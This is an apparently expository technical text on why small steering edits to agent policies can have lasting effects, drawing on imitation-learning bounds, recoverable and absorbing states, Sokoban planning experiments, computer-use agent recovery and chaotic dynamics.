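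*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how badly this can go, even when the problem looks easy. The learner sees an expert's trajectories but does not know the dynamics. The effect of any disturbance decays exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The expert's actions are deterministic and vary smoothly with the state.

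They prove that a learner can imitate the expert closely on the expert's own states and still fail when it runs its own policy. If the best achievable error on the expert's states is of order ε, there is a problem in their family on which the learner's cost over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ ε, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. This holds for every learning method that produces a "simple" policy, meaning one that is smooth, has no memory and uses no randomness beyond noise that is the same in every state.

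The heart of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner can't tell apart. Each has two state variables, x and y. With one choice of numbers, and with u the part of the action that acts on x, the variable x changes as follows:

- system 1: the next x is 1.5x + 0.75y + u, and its expert chooses u = −1.5x − 0.75y
- system 2: the next x is −0.875x + 0.75y + u, and its expert chooses u = 0.875x − 0.75y

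Both experts bring x to zero in one step. System 1 is also stable on its own, because x affects y and y then pulls x back. In the demonstrations that start in this part of the state space, x is always zero, so they show that the expert responds to y with −0.75y but not how it responds to x.

Suppose the learner copies the response to y and guesses some response ax to x. Copying the response to y removes the pull that kept system 1 stable. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. These multipliers are 2.375 apart, so whatever a is, at least one of them has an absolute value of at least 1.1875. In that system, an error in x grows by at least 18.75% per step and is more than 5,000 times larger after 50 steps.

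The initial error comes from another region of the state space, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate. Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system of this kind. As ordinary imitation training continued, the error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policy performed worse when run in the environment. Random actions did better than all the learned policies, since the environment is stable when left alone.

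Several conditions avoid the problem:

- If the loop with the learned policy is itself stable, the cost is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.
- If the demonstrations spread out in every direction around the expert's usual path, ordinary imitation suffers only limited growth in error.
- A policy that is not simple can escape this particular construction. It might alternate between two responses, choose between them at random with state-dependent effects, switch abruptly between nearby states, or use its history to work out which system it is in.

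The third way out is no longer reliable if the environment is unstable without feedback. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in enough dimensions, the error of any method that learns only from the expert's trajectories can grow like 2ᴴ.

### Executing actions in chunks

Many robot policies predict a *chunk* of several actions and execute them before observing the environment again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this can keep errors from growing exponentially. The result requires the environment to be stable without feedback and the policy to be stable in the learner's own implicit model of the environment, which need not be accurate. With long enough chunks, the error over the whole run is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, regardless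 of the run's length.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that each time the policy observes the environment, a faulty reaction can multiply the gap by 10, while the environment alone multiplies it by 0.8 per step. If the policy reacts at every step, the gap can grow eightfold each time. If it reacts only every 11 steps, the gap changes by a factor of at most 10 × 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.86 between reactions, so it shrinks. The number of steps needed between reactions grows only with the logarithm of the reaction's multiplier.

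Zhang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while predicting longer chunks without executing them helped much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking failed badly. Adding noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations worked instead, because it showed the learner how the expert recovers.

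Later work casts doubt on stability as the main reason chunking helps in practice. Goyal's results fit the theory poorly, because few of the measured states showed the contraction it assumes everywhere. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Averaged over 90 simulated tasks, these delayed policies did at least as well as chunking. They reduce compounding errors, as chunking does, but they are also a better match for human demonstrators, whose actions were easier to predict from an observation about ten steps old than from the current one. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) points out that the best robot policies from reinforcement learning and model predictive control replan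 as fast as they can. That would be odd if frequent feedback were generally harmful.

### From imitators to edited policies

Applying these results to steering is an inference, because the theorems compare an expert with a learner rather than a base policy with an edited version of it. The cases are alike in that an edited policy can also act almost like the base policy on the states the base policy visits but respond differently just outside them. A small per-step effect measured on recordings of the base policy therefore doesn't guarantee that the edited loop contracts.

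The analogy is weak in another respect. The lower bound describes the worst case for a learner that cannot try out its policy, and nothing suggests that a typical steering vector comes close to it. A researcher with a simulator can also run the edited policy and observe the result. If the edit were active in both the disturbed and undisturbed runs of Goyal's pairs, the gap between them would show whether the edited loop itself contracts.

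## Recoverable mistakes and policies that correct them

An edited run can permanently diverge from the unedited one and still earn almost the same reward. The loss depends on how much each wrong action lowers the total reward when the base policy chooses the actions that follow.

Let π(s) be the action that a deterministic base policy takes in state s. The task is *recoverable* with constant μ if, at every step of the episode,

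Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) ≤ μ for all states s and actions a

Q(s, a) assumes that the base policy acts from the next step on, so a single wrong action can lower the expected return by at most μ. "Wrong" here only means different from the base policy's choice. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) used this condition to study policies that imitate an expert, and *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) states it in terms of reward. For steering, the base policy takes the expert's place.

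### Recovery, contraction and reversibility

Recoverability doesn't require contraction, which means that different runs come back together, or reversibility, which means that the system can get back to an earlier state. Suppose a mouse in a maze loses one point per step until it reaches cheese. It comes to a fork where one-way flaps lead into two corridors, one 10 squares long and the other 11, each with its own piece of cheese at the end. If the mouse takes the longer corridor, it can't go back through the flap, and its run never meets the run through the shorter one. The mistake is still recoverable, because the mouse loses only one extra point.

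Whether a mistake is recoverable depends on the policy as well as the environment. Without the flaps, the mouse could walk back from a wrong turn at any time. But if only one corridor has cheese, worth 100 points, and the base policy waits forever at the end of the empty one, the mouse gets no reward after a wrong turn. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar failure in self-driving cars. A car that imitates human drivers may learn that its previous action is the best predictor of the next one. If it brakes once by mistake, it then keeps braking, although nothing prevents it from driving on.

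Contraction does help, as long as no single step can carry a large penalty. Ross and colleagues point out that μ stays small when the effect of the starting state fades quickly under the base policy. Suppose the mouse that changes rooms with probability 0.1 gets one point for every step in the right-hand room. Putting it in the left-hand room instead loses at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 points, however long the episode lasts. But if a drone receives a large penalty for entering forbidden airspace, returning quickly to its path doesn't undo that penalty.

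### A bound on the loss

Let ε(s) be the probability that the edited policy picks an action other than π(s). With a deterministic base policy, this is exactly the per-step effect TV(s). The performance difference identity then gives

J(π) − J(π′) = Σₜ Σₛ d′ₜ(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) [Qₜ(s, π(s)) − Qₜ(s, a)]

The bracket is zero whenever the edited policy agrees with the base policy, and at most μ otherwise. So

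J(π) − J(π′) ≤ μ Σₜ Σₛ d′ₜ(s) ε(s) = μ ε H

where H is the number of steps and ε is the average of ε(s) over the states that the *edited* policy visits.

In an episode of 200 steps with ε = 0.02 and μ = 1, the edit changes four actions on average. Each change lowers the return by at most one point, so the expected loss is at most 4. A pulse edit that lasts five steps with the same ε lowers the expected return by at most 0.1, however long the episode is. The bound limits only the loss, and an edit may also raise the return if the base policy is not optimal.

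### Three small decision problems

Spencer and colleagues use three small problems to show how much recovery matters. In each, one state, s₁, has no penalty and every other state has a penalty of 1 per step. The base policy takes action a₁ in s₁ and a₂ everywhere else. After a mistake, it returns to s₁ in one step in the first problem, in k steps in the second, and never in the third.

A pulse edit that forces a single wrong action in s₁ loses 1, k or all of the remaining steps. The table covers a sustained edit that makes the policy pick the wrong action with probability 0.02 in every state for 200 steps. Here k = 5, and we assume that a wrong action on the way back delays the return by one step.

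| Recovery by the base policy | μ | Bound on the loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one step | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| In five steps | 5 | 20 | about 18 |
| Never | up to 200 | 800, so no better than the maximum of 200 | about 152 |

With one-step recovery, the bound is exact. With five-step recovery, the loss is slightly below the bound because the system can't leave s₁ again while it is still returning. Without recovery, μ grows with episode length, so the bound grows with the square of that length. "Absorbing states and irreversible actions" covers that case.

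In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) interpret the constant as the number of steps recovery takes, and give a condition that a researcher could test in a simulator. The condition is that taking any one action and then following the base policy for k − 1 steps gives the same state distribution as following the base policy for all k steps. A mistake then has no effect on the state distribution after k steps, so with rewards between 0 and 1 it can reduce the total reward by at most k.

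### When the edit also blocks the correction

One objection is that the constant μ describes what happens if the base policy takes over after a mistake, but a sustained edit remains active. It also affects the model's behavior in the states where a correction is needed, and may prevent that correction.

In the one-step problem, suppose that an edit changes only 2% of actions in s₁ but all of them in the costly state. The policy then never recovers from its first mistake, so the expected loss is about 152, as if recovery were impossible, even though μ is still 1.

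The bound still holds, because ε is an average over the states that the edited policy visits. On average, the edited policy takes about 49 of its 200 actions in s₁ and 151 in the costly state, so ε is about 0.76 and the bound is 1 × 0.76 × 200 = 152. It would be a mistake to measure ε on recordings of the base policy, because that policy never visits the costly state, and its recordings give ε = 0.02 and a predicted loss of at most 4.

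An edit can also have a lasting effect by stopping the policy from correcting mistakes that the edit didn't cause. Suppose gusts of wind push a drone off its path in 2% of steps, and the base policy corrects each push at once. An edit that changes nothing on the path but cancels every correction has an average per-step effect of only about 0.02 on the states the base policy visits, yet it leaves the drone off course from the first gust onwards.

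Recordings of the base policy give a much weaker guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most εH², a result Ross and colleagues take from earlier work. The chance that the edited run has gone wrong by step t is at most tε, and it may then lose up to one point of reward at every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared horizon to the inability to recover from mistakes, and caps the bound at H, the most a run can lose. For a 200-step episode, the bound is therefore uninformative once ε reaches 0.005.

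Spencer and colleagues prove a result between the two. If the edited policy visits no state more than C times as often as the base policy does, the loss is at most CμεH, with ε measured on the base policy's states. With C = 3, the earlier bound of 4 becomes 12. No such C exists in the example with the blocked correction. A researcher could address this by disturbing the base policy while recording it, since the argument only requires recordings that cover the states the edited policy reaches.

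If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once με reaches 1, even when ε is measured on the edited policy's own states. This happens easily when actions are continuous, because almost any edit changes every motor command slightly, which puts ε close to 1. A better measure is how far the edit moves the action. If Q changes by at most L per unit of change in the action, and the edit moves actions by e on average, the loss is at most LeH. Like ε, e has to be measured on the edited policy's own states. The examples of Simchowitz and colleagues show that a small e on the base policy's states guarantees little.

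Some evidence from robots fits the objection. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a strong constant edit kept a robot moving fast in cluttered scenes and significantly lowered its success. A regulated edit weakened when high speed became harmful. These results don't show that the constant edit blocked corrections, because excess speed can also cause the first collision.

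### Steering a navigation policy out of failure

An edit can also supply a correction that the base policy fails to make. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues ran robot trials with AwareVLN, a model that follows written route instructions, covering 8 scenes and 12 instructions. They turned the edit on only after a failure, and it rescued 59.3% of the failed runs. The published percentages are consistent with 43 trials, in which the robot succeeded 16 times on its own and the edit rescued 16 of the other 27 runs.

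In the rescued runs, the environment still allowed success. The same wrong turn did much more harm with the base policy in control than it did once the edit was on.

In simulation, AwareVLN reasoned explicitly, as the edit pushes it to do, in 12% of its decisions with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a low-mounted fisheye camera like the robot's. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues then tested the vector on 306 decisions with the fisheye camera:

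| Strength of the edit | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with the steering vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Reasoning with a random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The real-robot experiments used a steering strength of 3. The vector came entirely from simulation with the usual camera and carried over to a new camera and the real world without retraining.

It is less clear that reasoning rescued the robot. Steering with the random vector didn't produce reasoning, but the real-world trials didn't include that comparison, and a policy stuck in a loop might escape after almost any disturbance. The trials also didn't test the same edit applied from the start.

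### Whether computer-use agents can go back

Computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by mouse and keyboard, make a harder test, because much of a computer's state is not on the screen. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether such agents can return to an earlier state after a mistake. Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Let an agent complete a task, replay its actions three times, and keep the run only if every replay succeeds.
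2. Pick a state along the run as the target. From there, instruct the same model to go off course, usually for one action.
3. Let the agent act for a limited number of steps.
4. Check that the screen matches the target. Then replay the rest of the original actions and check that they still complete the task.

The replay is meant to catch hidden differences, such as when an agent changes a configuration file and then brings back a screen that looks identical. Bang and colleagues count a recovery as successful only if both checks pass. In a sample of cases where only one passed, human judges agreed 81.2% of the time that the recovery had failed.

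The agents rarely returned to an earlier state on their own. The table gives the results on OSWorld, a set of tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. Its last column comes from a separate test on whole tasks, in which a language model checked for errors and each agent then tried to go back before continuing.

| Agent | Returned unprompted, up to 2 steps | Returned unprompted, up to 10 steps | Task success without and with recovery attempts |
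|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3%, 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8%, 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3%, 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9%, 51.6% |

Explicit instructions to return to the target raised the recovery rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across Ubuntu and Windows tasks. The agents could therefore often undo mistakes they would otherwise have left alone. EvoCUA-32B gained little, and Bang and colleagues suspect that heavy training on runs that only move forward weakened its ability to go back.

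The unprompted test in this study closely resembles the aftermath of a pulse edit, although no one edited any activations. The agent takes a wrong action or two and then continues under its ordinary policy. The return rates don't measure μ, because an agent that opens the wrong menu can often finish the task from there without restoring the earlier screen. This may be why the rates for the three best agents fell when they had more steps, since an agent that continues its task moves away from the target. Estimating μ would require comparing task success with and without the wrong action.

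Returning to the right state seems to help. Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and restored an earlier state exactly by replaying the saved actions up to that point. With only a few retries allowed, the agent solved more tasks from there than by starting over. The benefit was much less certain when agents had to restore the state themselves. The changes in the last column of the table are at most 3.3 points, while the reported spread between runs reached 4.4. Some agents also carried on as if an incomplete recovery had worked. One tried to scroll through a font list that was no longer open, while a terminal window covered the screen.

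## Absorbing states and irreversible actions

Even a capable policy can't correct a mistake that leads to an absorbing state, because the system never leaves that state. An *irreversible action* makes some earlier states permanently unreachable, but the system may still move between other states. If a robot breaks a glass, it can keep moving, but the glass will be broken in every state it reaches. If we only care whether the glass ends up broken, we can treat all of those states as one absorbing state.

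### The algebra of absorbing chains

With a fixed policy, the closed loop is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. *A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains* (2022) calls such a chain *absorbing* if every state has some path to an absorbing state. The other states are *transient*, because the system eventually leaves them for good. Two blocks of the transition matrix describe everything that happens before absorption:

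- Q holds the probabilities of moving from one transient state to another.
- R holds the probabilities of moving from a transient state into each absorbing state.

The entry of Qᵏ in row i and column j is the probability that a system starting in state i is in state j after k steps. Adding these probabilities over all steps gives the *fundamental matrix*:

N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Entry Nᵢⱼ of the fundamental matrix N is the expected number of visits to state j from a start in state i, counting the start itself. *The Fundamental Matrix of a Finite Markov Chain*, a short explainer from the Princeton LIPS research group, derives two quantities from N. The sum of row i is the expected number of steps before absorption. The product B = NR gives the probability of each ending from each starting state, since it multiplies the expected visits to each state by the chance of exiting from there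 to that ending.

Suppose an edit changes Q to Q′ = Q + ΔQ and R to R′ = R + ΔR. From any transient state, the system either exits on the next step or moves to another transient state and continues from there. So B = R + QB, and likewise B′ = R′ + Q′B′ for the edited loop. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

B′ − B = ΔR + ΔQ B + Q′(B′ − B)

and solving for the difference gives

B′ − B = N′ (ΔR + ΔQ B), where N′ = (I − Q′)⁻¹

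This holds for an edit of any size. For a weak edit, N′ is close to N, which leaves the first-order formula

B′ − B ≈ N (ΔR + ΔQ B)

*Information Geometry of Absorbing Markov-Chain and Discriminative Random Walks* (2026) derives the change in N from the series. A small change dQ contributes a term Qᵏ dQ Qˡ for every k and l, which represents k ordinary steps, one changed step, then l ordinary steps. These terms sum to N dQ N. Substituting this into B = NR gives the same first-order formula.

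The term in brackets is the effect of editing one step and then returning to the base policy. The fundamental matrix multiplies that effect by the number of visits. This is the performance difference identity again, with a reward of 1 for one ending and 0 for the others.

At the fork in the cheese maze, the edit's whole effect came from a single visit. An edit can have an equally large effect by making a small change on each of many visits.

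### Gambler's ruin

In the *gambler's ruin* problem, a gambler bets one coin at a time until the money runs out or reaches a target. We can picture this as a ladder with rungs numbered 0 to 20. The gambler starts on rung 10, moves up or down one rung at a time, and stops for good at rung 0 or 20.

With even odds of moving up or down, the chance of ending at the top from rung i is i/20. An edit that raises the chance of moving up from 0.50 to 0.52 shifts 0.02 of probability from the rung below to the rung above. The chance of ending at the top is 0.1 higher from the rung above than from the rung below, so each step adds 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 to that chance. An unedited run lasts 100 steps on average, so the first-order formula gives a total rise of 0.2.

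| Ladder | Gain per visit | Average steps, unedited | First-order prediction | Average steps, edited | Actual chance of the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.002 | 100 | 0.70 | 95 | 0.69 |
| 100 steps | 0.0004 | 2,500 | 1.50 | 1,205 | 0.98 |

The last column comes from the standard formula 1 / (1 + (q/p)^(n/2)), where p is the chance of moving up, q the chance of moving down and n the number of steps on the ladder. On the longer ladder, the edit has a fifth as much effect per visit, but an unedited run has 25 times as many visits. The first-order prediction there is impossible because it uses the unedited number of visits, and the edit shortens the run. With the edited number of visits, the exact formula gives 0.5 + 1,205 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.98.

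Absorption preserves only the part of an edit's effect that still exists when the run ends. On the 20-step ladder, a pulse edit that acts only on the first step creates a total variation distance of 0.02 between the edited and unedited distributions right after the pulse. Nine tenths of that gap disappears as the gambler moves up and down, and the remaining tenth becomes a permanent increase of 0.002 in the chance of ending at the top.

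The effect of an edit also depends on which rung it acts on. An edit only on the middle rung, which a run visits 10 times on average, raises the chance of reaching the top to 0.52. An edit only on the rung just below the top, which a run visits about once, raises it to about 0.502. The edit adds the same amount per visit on every rung, so the difference comes entirely from the number of visits.

These are eventual outcomes, and many episodes are too short to reach them. In 200 steps on the longer ladder, the edit moves the gambler up about 8 rungs on average, and fewer than 1% of runs reach either end. A test this short would show almost no effect on the outcome, even though the edit almost determines it in the long run.

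### Failure states and goals

In the earlier problem without recovery, a sustained edit created a 2% chance of permanent failure at each of 200 steps. If the agent earns 1 point for every step that it starts before failing, its expected total is

1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) / 0.02 ≈ 49

out of a possible 200, whereas the same error rate costs at most 4 points when every mistake loses a single point. Extending the episode to 2,000 steps would raise the expected total only to 50, since about 98% of runs have already failed by step 200.

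With the same edit applied as a pulse for the first ten steps, runs lose about 36 points on average. But about 82% of runs lose nothing, and the other 18% lose at least 190 points. A researcher who looked only at the surviving runs would conclude that the pulse had no lasting effect.

An absorbing state preserves an edit's effect just as well when the outcome is good. If the base policy never finishes a task, and an edit creates a 2% chance per step of finishing it, the agent finishes within 200 steps in about 98% of runs. Because completion is permanent, the base policy can't undo it after the edit stops. A weak edit can therefore be enough to reach a permanent goal if it has time to act and doesn't also make permanent failure possible.

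After absorption, no edit can change the outcome, however strong it is. Steps after absorption add nothing to the formula, because N counts only visits to transient states, but they can still distort a measurement. If an agent fails at step 50 and the simulator keeps running to step 200, three quarters of the recorded per-step effects come from steps when no action could matter. The failed robot episodes under strong steering in "Edits adjusted by feedback during an episode" are a practical example, because reducing the edit after a failure is too late to change the outcome.

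### States with rare exits

Few real states are perfectly absorbing. For example, a robot stuck behind a chair may eventually slip free. Whether a state is absorbing in practice depends on the chance of leaving it during the remaining steps.

Suppose the mouse with two rooms changes rooms with probability 0.0001 per step, and a pulse edit raises the probability of finding it in the right-hand room by 0.3. After 200 steps the increase is still about 0.29, so in an episode of that length the result is almost the same as if the mouse could not change rooms. After 10,000 steps the increase has fallen to about 0.04. As a rough rule, a state behaves like an absorbing one when the exit probability per step times the number of remaining steps is well below one.

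A nearly absorbing state resembles a truly absorbing one for pulses that end before the system enters it. But a sustained edit can change the chance of leaving a nearly absorbing state, which no edit can do for a truly absorbing one. If an edit raises the mouse's chance of leaving the left-hand room from 0.0001 to 0.01 per step, the chance of leaving within 200 steps rises from 2% to 87%, even though the per-step effect is less than 0.01.

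### Steering an agent that can only push

Sokoban combines moves that the player can undo with moves that it can't. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the board has 8 × 8 squares, four boxes and four targets, and an episode ends when all the boxes are on targets or after roughly 115 to 120 steps. The agent can usually walk back the way it came, but how much a push makes permanent depends on where the box lands:

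- On open floor, the agent can walk round the box and push it back, if nothing blocks the way.
- Against an unbroken wall, the box can slide along the wall but never come away from it.
- In a corner, the box never moves again. If the corner is a target, the box is safely home. Otherwise the level is usually lost.

After a box gets stuck in the wrong corner, the agent can keep walking and pushing other boxes until time runs out. Further edits may change what it does, but none can make the level solvable.

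The agent's network has three recurrent layers. Each keeps a *cell state*, a memory with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the 32 numbers for one square. One kind predicts whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction. The other predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe has five possible answers, the four directions and "never", and one vector for each. To edit the agent's plan for a square, the researchers added the vector for the desired answer to the cell state at that square.

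The tests of the long-route edits described earlier used 200 levels for walking and 200 for box pushing, each set made from 25 designs in eight rotated and reflected versions. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, the tests also used vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Long walk, trained vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long box route, trained vectors | Long box route, random vectors |
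|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets. Perhaps almost any large disturbance along the short route can sometimes make the agent leave it. The trained vectors were still clearly better, especially at the last layer.

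The edits also changed the agent's internal plan. Bush and colleagues used the probes to read the plan after four steps, and it followed the long route in the individual levels they showed. They did not report how often the plan changed. Making the vectors too strong or too weak lowered the success rate. Leaving out the "never" vectors along the short route hurt the walking edits much more than the box edits, which suggests that the agent plans the two kinds of route differently.

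Redirecting a walk in these levels has little permanent effect. Each extra step subtracts 0.01 points, while finishing the level earns 10, so an edit can change the route in nearly every run and hardly affect the return. Box routes are riskier because a misplaced push can make the level impossible to finish. That might explain some of their lower success rate, but the published rates don't separate runs where a box got stuck from runs where the agent took the short route.

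### Edits before an irreversible push

Another set of 200 levels tests irreversibility more directly. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. The agent starts one square from the first box. If it pushes this box straight onto the nearby target, it earns a point at once but blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve the level, it has to push the box out of the way first.

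The unedited agent solved none of the 200 levels. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps first, so its network had more time to plan, it solved the great majority. In a related set of levels, longer corridors required more waiting. With 14-square corridors, the agent needed three extra steps to solve at least half of the levels. The agent could evidently find the right plan but usually acted before it had.

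Edits could replace the waiting. Bush and colleagues added the vector for "the agent will step onto the entrance square", the vector for "the agent will push this box out of the way", or both. They repeated the edit at every internal computation until the box moved. When the edit used suitable layers and strengths, the agent went on to solve levels it otherwise always failed.

At the second layer, the vector for stepping onto the entrance worked well, while the vector for moving the box did no better than random ones. At the third layer, the box vector worked much better than the entrance vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its plans at or just after the second layer, so a plan to enter the corridor can override the plan to block it only if the edit comes early enough in the network.

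This is close to a pulse edit that ends when the agent takes an irreversible action. The agent's memory may also have carried some of the effect forward, but the board alone is enough to explain why the effect lasted. The base policy could finish the level with the corridor open, but no edit or extra planning time could have made the level solvable after the wrong push.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another Sokoban network with the same architecture and found a simpler way to edit its plans. Individual channels of its memory represent movement in a particular direction, so a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move that way from there. They edited these channels at 10,000 steps of ordinary play and checked whether the agent's next action changed to the one they wanted:

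| What they edited | Next action changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Both sets of channels | 88.1% |
| Probe vectors for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe vectors for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels scored lower because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was pushing one. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

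The 20.7% success rate for agent-movement probes is far below the 90% to 99% that Bush and colleagues achieved on long walks. However, the networks, levels and edits differed, and Bush and colleagues kept discouraging the short route at every step. An edit with a modest success rate on single actions may still reliably change the route if it is sustained, because it gets many chances to act before the agent commits to one. It gets far fewer chances when the first push decides the outcome of the level.

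### Learning to recognise irreversible states

A programmer can write down many of the rules for stuck boxes in Sokoban, but it is often unclear in advance which states are irreversible for a robot. Researchers first worked on this problem to reduce the human effort needed to train robots, because a robot that has pushed an object off a table can learn nothing more until somebody puts it back.

An early algorithm, Leave No Trace, checked whether the agent had returned to its usual starting states and requested a reset if it hadn't. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a classifier to predict whether a state is irreversible. It defines a state as reversible if some policy can take the agent from the starting states to that state and back.

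Their method takes advantage of absorption to save on labels. Once a run has entered an irreversible state, every later state in that run is irreversible too. A person therefore needs to find only one switching point, and binary search finds it quickly:

1. Label the state in the middle of the run.
2. If it is reversible, so is everything before it, and the search continues in the second half.
3. If it is irreversible, so is everything after it, and the search continues in the first half.

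A run of 10,000 steps needs about 14 labels instead of 10,000. These labels train the classifier. During learning, the algorithm uses the classifier to give any action that leads to an irreversible state a value lower than any the task's rewards can produce. When the classifier indicates that the agent is stuck, the agent requests a reset. On difficult simulated manipulation tasks, Xie and colleagues needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier algorithms.

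Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If the classifier's error is at most δ in every state, the learned policy's loss is at most 2δ(Rmax − Rmin + ε) / (1 − γ)², where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards per step, ε is the extra penalty and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, a negligible ε and γ = 0.99, this bound is lower than the largest possible loss only if δ is below about 0.005.

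Such a classifier could in principle warn a researcher that a steering edit is about to cause something permanent, but it would need adapting. Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy never has to enter an irreversible state, so they can penalise all such states. This assumption does not hold in Sokoban, where a box on a corner target can't be moved again but is correctly placed. The classifier also learns from states that the agent visits during training, and a steered policy may reach states outside that set.

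More recent work teaches a policy to be careful at risky moments without labelling any states as irreversible. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to choose its next actions and how many of them to carry out before looking at the environment again. In one Sokoban example, a policy that always executes four actions at a time miscounts its pushes and drives a box into a corner on the third. The adaptive policy looks again right after the risky push, then executes longer sequences where the moves are safe.

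On Sokoban, the adaptive policy succeeded 3.1 percentage points more often than the best fixed number of actions and used about a quarter fewer steps. On a sliding-tile puzzle, where the player can undo every move, the gain was 15.6 points. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the puzzles had different limits on how often the policy could look. But the sliding-tile result shows that avoiding irreversible mistakes can't be the only benefit of looking again at the right time.

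## Chaotic dynamics and the growth of small differences

An effect can also last without any absorbing state. In a chaotic loop, a tiny difference between two runs grows exponentially until they are no more alike than two runs from unrelated starting points. A one-line rule is enough to produce this behaviour:

yₜ₊₁ = 4yₜ(1 − yₜ)

This rule, the *logistic map*, involves no chance and keeps y between 0 and 1. The table follows two runs that start 0.0001 apart.

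| Step | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.2000 | 0.6400 | 0.5854 | 0.9708 | 0.1478 | 0.0002 |
| Second run | 0.2001 | 0.6402 | 0.5815 | 0.9734 | 0.2492 | 0.7434 |
| Gap | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0039 | 0.0026 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

The gap sometimes shrinks, as it does between steps 5 and 6, but in the long run a very small gap doubles per step on average. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the natural logarithm of that average factor, here ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In general, if g₀ is the initial gap and gₜ the gap after t steps,

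λ = (1/t) ln(gₜ / g₀)

for a very long run and a vanishingly small g₀. A positive exponent means that small gaps grow, and a negative one means that they shrink.

### Stable, chaotic and unstable loops

A system with n state variables has n exponents, because a gap between two runs can grow in some directions and shrink in others. Almost any small gap has a component in the fastest-growing direction, and that component soon dominates. The largest exponent, λ₁, therefore determines how fast the runs separate.

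The sum of all the exponents gives the growth rate of a small volume of starting states. Suppose a system has exponents of 0.16 and −0.30. Each step stretches a small patch of states by about 17% in one direction and squeezes it by about 26% in the other, so its area shrinks by about 13%. The patch becomes a long, thin thread, which has to fold if the system stays within bounds.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use these two quantities to classify loops:

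| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable |

The earlier drone with a = 1.1 falls in the last row, since its only exponent is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095. But the signs alone can put a system in the wrong row. If a second variable halves at every step, the sum becomes 0.095 − 0.693 ≈ −0.6 and the system would be classified as chaotic, although the drone still flies off without limit. The logistic map would be classified as unstable because its single exponent is positive, yet y never leaves the range from 0 to 1. So it helps to check directly whether the state stays within bounds.

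### The predictability horizon

While a gap is small, it grows roughly as gₜ = g₀ e^(λt). Let Δ be the tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as a good prediction. Setting gₜ equal to Δ and solving for t gives the *predictability horizon*:

T = ln(Δ / g₀) / λ

For the logistic map with g₀ = 0.0001 and Δ = 1, this gives 13.3 steps, which fits the table above. An exponent of 0.161, typical of one walking policy described below, gives about 57 steps for the same gap and tolerance.

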